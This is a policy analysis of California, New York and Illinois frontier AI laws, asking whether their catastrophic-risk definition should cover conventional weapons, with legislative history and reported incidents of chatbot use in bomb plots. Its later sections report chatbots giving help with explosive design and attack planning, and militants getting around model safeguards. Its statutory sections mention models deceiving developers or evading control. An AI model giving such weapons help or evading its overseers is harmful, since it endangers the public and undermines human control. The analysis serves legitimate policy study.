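# Should state frontier AI laws cover conventional weapons, or any harm of comparable severity?

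## What the state laws cover and what the two proposals would add

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier AI laws, which place duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. All three laws apply to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, publish how they manage that risk, and report serious incidents to the state.

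Most of these duties depend on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. The definition lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (*CBRN*) weapons, but not *conventional weapons*, which are all other weapons, such as explosives, firearms, missiles and armed drones. It also has no general clause covering unlisted dangers of the same gravity. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had such a clause. A legislature could broaden the definition by listing more weapons or by restoring the general clause, and the two options have different drawbacks.

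### Three statutes

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the signing to July 6, while Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January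 1, 2027, so California's is the only one in force in December 2026.

The table compares their main terms as of mid-2026. It is based on the policy archive AGORA's copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and two official texts, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

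| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; published framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
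| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

### The shared definition

The three statutes define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can come from the way the developer builds, stores, uses or releases the model.

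Injuries count alongside deaths, though summaries tend to omit them. The synopsis in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, refers to "more than 50 deaths", although the full definition appears a page later. The difference matters a good deal for explosives, because a bomb that kills 10 people and seriously injures 45 exceeds the threshold. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. All the harm must come from a single incident, so if a model helped a hundred people carry out separate shootings, each with a handful of victims, the casualties would not be added together.

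The incident must be large enough and must also involve the model doing one of three things. Lawyers call the parts of such a definition "limbs."

The CBRN limb covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The crime limb covers a model that, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The control limb covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

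Only the CBRN part of the definition covers help that a model gives to a human wrongdoer. The other two parts cover what the model itself does when it runs without supervision or gets out of control. This explains most of the gap, because when a person misuses a model as an adviser, the definition applies only if the weapon is on the list. The statutes also do not define "expert-level" assistance or "meaningful" oversight, so developers must decide what those words require, at least until a court does.

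Each statute excludes three kinds of risk from its definition. One is risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the statutes' term for a general-purpose model of any size). This exclusion in effect limits the definition to *uplift*, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model compared with other available means. Another is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

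The remaining exclusion, for "lawful activity of the federal government", keeps a good deal of military and intelligence work outside the definition, whatever weapon is involved. There is no similar exclusion for state police forces or foreign governments, and it is unclear whether a private contractor's work for a federal agency counts as the government's own activity.

The state laws differ in the provisions around the definition, but not in the list of weapons. California repeats the definition in the Labor Code's whistleblower protections, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so the protections also cover an employee of a frontier developer who raises concerns about one of its smaller models. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and neither New York nor Illinois has a matching clause. New York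 exempts academic research on AI models at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

### What the definition triggers

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model to pose such a risk, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights (the trained parameters needed to run the model). When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

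Developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish a short report for each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must also report incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three statutes mention only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties risks no fine under those clauses.

Incident reporting depends on a second term, *critical safety incident*, which covers four kinds of event. The first is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The third and fourth are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights. These two count if they cause even one death or bodily injury, so the threshold of 50 does not apply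 to them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

All three states forbid a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban, too, covers only risks that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A company would breach it by misleading the public about how readily its model would help with nerve agents, but not by doing the same about truck bombs, although consumer-protection law might still apply.

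Whistleblower protection works similarly, but is broader in Illinois. California and Illinois both protect safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or a violation of the state's AI act. But the Illinois act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whatever its source. An engineer in Chicago who reported that a model was giving out bomb designs would probably have protection today. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

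Only Illinois requires an independent audit, every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to determine whether the model is safe.

The state laws mainly require disclosure. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers must disclose. A company could find that its model poses a serious catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that finding, and still release the model if its own framework allowed it. That condition has some force, because a company that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law in all three states.

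New York and Illinois attach one condition to release, which works as a registration requirement and involves no judgment about how dangerous a model is. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The penalty for going without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs.

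A wider definition would therefore require developers to do more testing, publish more assessments and report more incidents, and it would give them more ways to incur penalties for mistakes in that work. It would not by itself keep any model off the market, so the burden on developers would be smaller than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The public would gain information, with no guarantee that anyone would act on it.

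### A bombing and an unsupervised killing

Suppose a man asks a frontier model how to build a very large bomb. The model gives him expert help he could not have found elsewhere, correcting his design and telling him where to place the device. He sets it off in a crowded station and kills 60 people.

The harm is well above the threshold, and the model contributed materially to it. But the CBRN limb does not cover the case, because "chemical weapon" usually means one that works by poisoning, not an ordinary explosive charge, and no other category on the list fits better. The crime limb does not apply either, because the man committed the murders and the model only advised him. The control limb probably does not apply, since the model did what its user asked. The argument that a model talked out of its safeguards has evaded its developer's control looks weak, because it was the user who evaded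 that control.

So the developer had no duty under these statutes to assess the danger beforehand and has none to report the bombing afterwards. Both duties would apply if the man had spread radioactive material with the same charge or released a nerve agent in the same station, even if the number of deaths were the same.

Suppose a frontier model controlling a group of armed drones attacks a public gathering and kills 60 people, with nobody supervising it or able to step in. The drones are conventional weapons too, but that doesn't matter here because the crime limb has no list of weapons. The case may well fall within the definition if a human who did the same would be guilty of murder.

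It is uncertain whether the crime limb covers attacks with autonomous weapons. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one, but a person may still have launched it, set the boundaries of its search area and watched a screen. Whether that amounts to meaningful supervision is open to dispute. The more closely a murderer directs the drones, the weaker the case under the crime limb becomes, even though the harm to the victims is the same. Murder also depends on a state of mind, so a court would have to decide what intention to attribute to the imagined human. The list of crimes is short and omits manslaughter and arson. A lawful attack by the federal government's own forces is excluded however these questions are answered.

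The laws thus already cover some of what people fear from autonomous weapons, through the crime limb and, if a model escapes control, the control limb. They do not cover help with conventional weapons under human direction.

### The two proposals

A *named-weapons clause* would add conventional weapons, autonomous weapons or both to the list of CBRN weapons. In its simplest form, it would insert a word or two into the CBRN limb and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. The station bombing would then count. The threshold would still screen out ordinary gun crime and small explosives. The exclusion for public information would still apply, and would probably exclude more than it does for CBRN weapons because so much about firearms and explosives is already in print. Naming autonomous weapons would add less, since the crime limb covers the clearest cases, but it could settle some doubts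 about supervision.

The alternative, a *comparable-severity clause*, would add a general category for unlisted harms as grave as the listed ones, as SB 1047 did. It would cover the bombing without naming bombs, and it could also cover events that no list of weapons would include, such as an arson campaign that someone plans with a model's help, if a single fire were destructive enough.

The general clause would work differently in the current statutes than it did in SB 1047, however, because the current definition already sets a severity threshold in deaths, injuries and dollars. If that threshold applied to the new clause, nearly any incident above it would be of comparable severity to the listed ones, so the clause would effectively remove the requirement that the model do one of three specified things. Developers would then have to look for every way a model might materially contribute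 to a disaster of that size, instead of working through a short list. If the threshold did not apply, developers and courts would have to decide what "comparable" means. Either way, the general clause is the larger change. It would protect better against unforeseen dangers, but it would also make it harder for a company to know when it has complied.

The sources consulted contain no proposal since 2025 to make either change to the three laws, though one may exist elsewhere. In these sources, legislators are moving towards the existing definition or a narrower one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found legislators moving away from SB 1047's broad approach. The federal drafts of 2026 also stay close to the states' wording.

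Industry has not pressed for a longer list either. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, recommended a definition in line with SB 53's. It gave priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could amplify those three. It did not include conventional weapons, and it did not make chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons priorities. Anthropic added that the covered risks may need adjusting as understanding of AI capabilities evolves.

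The statutes provide some opportunities for such an adjustment, though California's is the least useful. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The responsible agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their acts in yearly reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029 respectively. No bill contains either amendment and no campaign is pushing for one, so the question is largely analytical for now.

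## What the legislative records show about the omission

SB 1047 had a comparable-severity clause from its early versions to the final text of August 2024, but its successor, SB 53, had none by July 2025. The committees that analysed the two bills explained many other changes in detail, but gave no reason for dropping the clause or for listing only CBRN weapons. They did explain why the listed dangers deserved attention, and part of that explanation applies equally to a large conventional bomb.

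### The clause in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's bill at first used the term "hazardous capability". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the March 20 version, describes four kinds. The three specific ones were enabling someone to make or use a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties, enabling at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and autonomously doing that much damage through conduct that would be criminal if a human did it. The fourth covered other "comparably severe threats" to public safety and security.

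By June the clause referred to "other grave threats" of comparable severity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed "threats" to "harms", as shown in the marked-up bill text in its *SB 1047* (2024). The committee did not comment on the new word, but it did explain that the bill had switched confusingly between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms", and that it wanted to describe every danger as a critical harm. The edit was probably part of this effort to make the terms consistent and was not meant to narrow the clause.

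The same amendments made a bigger difference to the listed harms, which a developer would use to judge how severe an unlisted one is. In March, only the CBRN category referred to casualties, and the other two counted damage in dollars. From June, mass casualties counted in all three.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed at the end of August, defines critical harm as any of four things that a model causes or "materially enables":

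- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it, including soliciting or aiding such a crime;
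- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to the first three.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a developer applying the last item would have had to compare an unlisted harm with a standard that had no number. The $500 million figure was more precise, but it measured only damage. The 50-person threshold in the present laws would remove the doubt about casualties.

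The hypothetical station bombing would probably have met the SB 1047 definition through the general clause, since a bomb that kills as many people as a nerve agent is about as grave. The item on crimes might also have covered it, because a model that coaches a bomber could count as aiding murder, though it is debatable whether the model acts with limited human oversight when the bomber directs the conversation. SB 1047 therefore had two possible ways to cover conventional weapons, and the present laws have neither. A legislature that wanted to recover some of this coverage could restore the words about aiding a crime without the general clause.

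Legislators showed little sign of having conventional weapons in mind when they passed the clause. In the findings at the start of the bill, they warned of "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons" and of weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities, but did not mention explosives, firearms or drones.

Conventional weapons came up in the Senate only in passing, when the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. Altman said outside experts had tested the company's GPT-4 model for several dangers, including information on the proliferation of "conventional and unconventional weapons". The committee used the testimony to show that companies already tested their models for such dangers. It did not ask why the bill's list was shorter than OpenAI's.

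### The robot with a knife

In June 2024 the Assembly committee discussed a model that attacks people with an ordinary weapon. At the time, the bill counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The committee thought this test was too narrow. It warned that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife.

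The committee evidently wanted the bill to cover an attack with a conventional weapon when a model carried it out, though its example is a little odd, since few stabbing sprees cause mass casualties. It did not propose adding any weapon to the list, presumably because the item on autonomous crime would cover the robot's attack once the exemption was removed.

Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they meant the exemption to cover information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced it with a narrower one, for harms that result from publicly accessible information. It called this solution imperfect, partly because information on the internet might have come from another advanced model. The final bill dealt with that problem by excluding only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. SB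 53 has a similar exclusion.

Under the new exemption, the bill covered the robot again, but human bombers may have become harder to cover. The old test was how much harder the whole attack would have been without the model. A man who used a model to choose a design, find his mistakes and plan the placement might have met that test even if each fact was in print. Under the new wording, the developer could point to the books and websites where those facts appear, and the dispute would be over whether personal advice is the same as published information.

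### What opponents called vague

Business groups complained throughout 2024 that SB 1047 was vague. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, did not include the clause about "other grave harms" among its examples, though that clause seems an obvious choice.

In the spring, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the coalition said that developers could not tell which models the bill covered or which "industry best practices" they had to follow. It also objected to "novel concepts" in the assessment of hazardous capabilities. The definition of hazardous capabilities included the general clause, but the coalition did not single it out in the passages the committee quoted. In June, in a letter that the Assembly committee excerpted, the coalition complained of "various vague and impractical" requirements and again did not mention the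 clause.

The coalition made its most specific attack in August, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*. The letter urged legislators to vote no and included a section on vagueness and overbreadth. The coalition wrote that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns as well as weapons of mass destruction. It asked whether a developer could ever show "reasonable care" if it could not rule out every third-party misuse. It also objected to using computing power and cost to decide which models the bill covered. The comparable-severity clause does not appear in the letter.

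The phishing example is weaker than it sounds because a campaign would have qualified only if it caused mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or comparably grave harm, and very few do. The item on autonomous crime would have covered a fraud on that scale even without the general clause.

Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, told the Senate committee that the bill would make developers guard against "every conceivable harm", and many inconceivable ones. The committee presented this as part of the group's case against the bill's certification requirements. The objection would be fair against an open-ended clause, but the quoted passage does not refer to the one in the bill.

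In a letter to Wiener dated August 2, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill "troublingly vague". The firm also objected to the certificates that developers would have to file, in which company officers would describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause. It predicted that officers would struggle to decide which risks to include, and might face prosecution for leaving out a dire but unlikely one. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited accounting research which found that, above a certain level, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

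This argument is about certificates, but its point about padding also counts against a general clause in a disclosure law. A clause that covered every grave harm could fill the assessments published under SB 53 with remote possibilities and make the serious ones harder to find. The point about perjury no longer matters, since the present state laws rely mainly on civil penalties.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction. The statute it cited defines those weapons to include ordinary bombs, so the same argument would apply to a law on conventional weapons. The argument is not strong in either case, because a criminal statute punishes the bomber without requiring an AI developer to find out beforehand whether its model would help him.

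### How the bill's defenders replied

Opponents rarely mentioned the clause, so defenders had little reason to defend it. Their replies to the charge of vagueness were more general. The Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed with the charge, describing the bill's language on developers' obligations as "arguably overly vague" and noting how often the word "reasonable" appeared. Wiener promised to keep working on the problem.

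Wiener said that one term, the guidance that developers would have to follow, was deliberately broad because the field was still changing and nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines or name every body that would write them. The same reasoning would support a comparable-severity clause, because nobody can list every danger of a future model either.

Both committees also stressed how much harm had to be at stake for the bill to apply. The Senate committee called the required level of harm "substantial". The Assembly committee wrote that the bill would keep models off the market only in extreme cases, where they posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. When the Chamber of Progress dismissed such dangers as imaginary, the Senate committee cited the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both endorsed the bill.

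These replies are right about the size of the harm, but a high threshold is less help to a developer deciding what kinds of harm to look for. A company could understand that only disasters count and still not know whether to test its model on explosives, dam failures or food contamination.

Some supporters thought the definition was too narrow. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the Senate committee to remove the $500 million floor and count property damage from CBRN weapons. In the comments the committee quoted, even this group did not ask for the definition to cover conventional weapons.

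### The veto

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 in September 2025, it reprinted a long excerpt from Governor Newsom's veto message. Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He criticised it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted regulation to rest on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

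None of these objections concerns the comparable-severity clause or the choice of weapons, but they have conflicting implications for both. A governor who asks for evidence first is unlikely to welcome a clause about dangers that nobody has identified yet. But Newsom also called adaptability "critical", and a general clause would cover new dangers without another vote.

Newsom rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on evidence and science. The message therefore does not support the idea that the state later avoided conventional weapons because he considered them a federal matter.

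### SB 53 and marginal risk

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended that policymakers focus on *marginal risk*, meaning any risks general-purpose models create beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines.

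Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on that report. The same Assembly committee analysed it twice in 2025. The July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes a version that already had no general clause and required both harm on a stated scale and one of four "dangerous capabilities". By September the bill had the definition that is now law.

The table compares the final text of SB 1047, both versions of SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025. Both versions of SB 53 also covered models that evade control.

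| | Minimum harm | Help to people that counts | Unsupervised conduct that counts | General clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage except for CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons; precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or aiding them | Yes |
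| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | CBRN weapons | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or aiding them | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; help with cyberattacks | Cyberattacks; extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | No |
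| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft | No |

The definition widened in one respect over the summer of 2025, because the required number of victims fell from 100 to 50, but otherwise it narrowed. The July version counted the total harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so a series of bombings could have counted together, whereas the September version requires a single incident. The September version also replaced "serious or violent felony", a category in California law that includes arson, with a short list of crimes, and it removed help with cyberattacks, leaving only help with CBRN weapons.

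The Assembly committee wrote in September that amendments, including the changes to definitions, had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". That is a documented reason for the cuts made between July and September, but it does not explain why the bill has no general clause, since the clause was absent before those cuts began.

The committee gave the same justification for the remaining dangers in both analyses. Starting from the marginal-risk test, it argued that each listed capability would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. It reasoned that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen. It also argued that a model could now write the malicious code and find the weaknesses to exploit in a large cyberattack, which once took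 a skilled computer scientist.

This reasoning adequately supports including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole list. Neither of the committee's two worked examples involves radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that evades its developer's control is not doing something that human experts used to do. The argument also does not exclude conventional weapons. Building a bomb that destroys a station takes skill too, and a model that corrects a bomber's mistakes helps him more than a search engine would. The committee did not discuss whether current models give that kind of help.

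The Working Group's report may better explain the omission. In his statement in the July analysis, Wiener quotes the report on the growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Those subjects correspond closely to the parts of the SB 53 definition. The bill's drafters appear to have followed the evidence that the experts emphasised and kept the customary phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear", which brought in some weapons with less evidence behind them. This would be a reasonable way to draft a law, but neither Wiener nor the committee said they left out conventional weapons for this reason.

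Industry's remaining objections to SB 53 also do little to explain the omission. In September the Chamber and two other trade groups criticised the revenue threshold, the handling of trade secrets, the penalties and the whistleblower rules. The passages that the committee reproduced include no complaint about the list of weapons. The groups did want a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower section, because they considered terms such as "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, and they would very likely have objected to "comparable severity" for the same reason. Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, so its stated objection to SB 1047 was to what developers had to do rather than to which harms they had to consider.

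### The footnote on autonomous weapons

Both SB 53 analyses mention autonomous weapons in a footnote to the committee's summary of the International AI Safety Report. That report, a review by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries led by Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to the footnote, it does not address lethal autonomous weapon systems because these are "typically narrow AI systems specifically developed for that purpose". A narrow system is built for a particular task, such as recognising vehicles from the air.

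The committee was describing the limits of someone else's report, and it did not say that it had left autonomous weapons out of SB 53 for the same reason. The reason would make sense for SB 53, which applies only to frontier models. Naming autonomous weapons in its definition would not extend the law to the specialised software that guides most of them. Newsom identified the same limit when he remarked on smaller, specialised models.

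The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions. A company could make a general-purpose frontier model part of a weapon by connecting it to a group of drones, or a user could have one help build a weapon by asking it to write targeting software. The footnote gives no reason to ignore either case. It also does not apply to explosives and firearms, where the main concern is a chatbot's advice.

### New York and Illinois

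The RAISE Act took a similar course, but it had no general clause to remove, at least in the version that passed in June 2025. That version defined critical harm by a number of victims or an amount of damage, and required either a CBRN weapon or a crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Like SB 1047, it included aiding and abetting among the crimes, which left some room to argue that help with a bombing counted. The California Assembly committee noted that the RAISE Act and SB 53 defined their risks similarly.

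The March 2026 amendments aligned New York's definition with California's. They lowered the threshold to more than 50 victims, added the part about models that evade control, and removed the broad reference to crimes along with the words about aiding and abetting. Illinois then used nearly the same definition.

The close match suggests that New York and Illinois cared more about consistency with California than about deciding for themselves which weapons to cover. If so, the three statutes mainly reflect California's 2025 decision to limit the weapons covered to CBRN, and they should not count as three independent judgments that this limit is right.

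### Was the omission deliberate?

A plausible explanation is that SB 53's drafters removed the general clause to make the bill narrower and more certain. The governor had vetoed the bill's predecessor and asked for evidence, and the industry had spent a year complaining about vagueness. The committee's description of SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" fits this explanation. But it remains an inference, and the coalition didn't mention the clause in its August letter, which counts somewhat against it.

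Conventional weapons may have been left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. SB 1047 backed its short list of weapons with a general clause, so nobody needed to ask whether the list was complete. SB 53 kept the familiar CBRN phrase but not the general clause, so the list alone determined which weapons counted. The committee justified the list by what it included and did not consider what it left out.

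This history weakens the argument that the laws shouldn't be amended because legislators have already considered conventional weapons and rejected them. The analyses describe no proposal to add these weapons, so there was nothing to reject. The argument is stronger against adding the general clause, because Wiener wrote both bills and must have known that the second one lacked it. A court asked to read the present definition broadly might also consider the omission of the clause, since judges sometimes infer that a legislature that leaves out earlier wording meant to leave out its effect. That inference is weaker here than usual because SB 1047 never became law and SB 53 was a new bill.

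## Incidents and tests of AI help with conventional weapons

California's committees approved SB 53 in 2025 without discussing whether AI models help people build or use conventional weapons, and the only evidence available then was a few police cases. Since then, a Cambridge researcher has interviewed former Boko Haram fighters about their use of chatbots, federal investigators have obtained attack plans from four leading AI platforms, and Anthropic has described weapons engineers who used its models to write guidance software. The evidence is fairly good that people seek this kind of help and often get it, but much weaker on whether the help has made any attack deadlier.

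### Mass casualties without AI

Attacks with conventional weapons have passed the laws' threshold of 50 casualties many times without AI. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. A gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people and wounded hundreds more on one night in October 2017. In October 2023, an attack with armed drones killed more than 80 people at a military graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria. Other attacks pass the threshold only when serious injuries are counted. In 2016, the gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people and wounded 53.

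The $1 billion damage threshold is harder to reach with a bomb than the casualty threshold. A common estimate of the damage from the Oklahoma City bombing is about $650 million in 1995 prices. Most bombings that qualified would do so because of their casualties, although an attack on a power grid might cause $1 billion in damage without killing anyone.

Terrorists have seldom done as much harm with the weapons the laws do list. The sect Aum Shinrikyo killed about a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, though thousands went to hospital. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

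Both sides can use these figures. Supporters of a change can point out that a law about catastrophes omits the weapons that most often cause harm on the scale the law uses to define one. Opponents can answer that McVeigh did not need AI, and that it makes little sense to put duties on AI companies where AI adds little. The case for covering bombs and guns is weak under the marginal-risk test if attackers can already learn all they need without AI.

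A small contribution to a common kind of attack can matter more than a large contribution to a rare one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 conventional attacks above the threshold happen each year and AI raises that number by 5%, adding one attack a year. If a CBRN attack of the same size happens once in 20 years and AI doubles the rate, AI adds one attack every 20 years. AI's contribution to the rarer kind would do more harm if the CBRN attack were an engineered pandemic that killed a million people. That possibility is the best reason for treating biological weapons differently, but it is a weaker reason for listing radiological weapons and leaving out truck bombs.

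### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On January 1, 2025, an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

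In May of that year, Guy Edward Bartkus died when his car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast injured four other people. The FBI said Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying much of the material, so the chatbot was at most one of Bartkus's sources of help.

Neither attack came near the threshold, and if OpenAI's account is right, the answers its model gave the Las Vegas attacker would also fall under the exclusion for public information. A named-weapons clause would not have required a report on either attack. They matter as signs of what a more capable attacker might do with a more capable model.

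A deadlier case followed in India, where a bomb exploded near New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of the internet, found that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the explosion. This does not show that ChatGPT's answers improved the bomb. Showing that would require comparing the chat records with the device and with what the cell already knew.

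The number of cases has grown since. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also mentions a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he may have used AI in the planning. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

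Eleven plots in nearly two years is a small number when more than a billion people use AI. The count is probably too low, because the authorities learn of a chatbot's role only if they recover the conversations or the company reports them. Many attackers will soon consult chatbots as they once used search engines, so evidence of chatbot use in a case will become less significant.

### The Boko Haram interviews

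The fullest account of what chatbots contribute comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions.

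Boko Haram used AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, for attacks throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025, according to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026). A former commander described a workshop at which outside instructors, whom the fighters called "the white guys", taught dozens of members to use chatbots on laptops that came with encryption software. The instructors were probably from the Islamic State network.

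Juelich, in a summary quoted by ADF Magazine, says that AI helped with attack planning, weapons troubleshooting and the design of explosive devices, and that users got around some of the safeguards. ICCT says the militants used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful.

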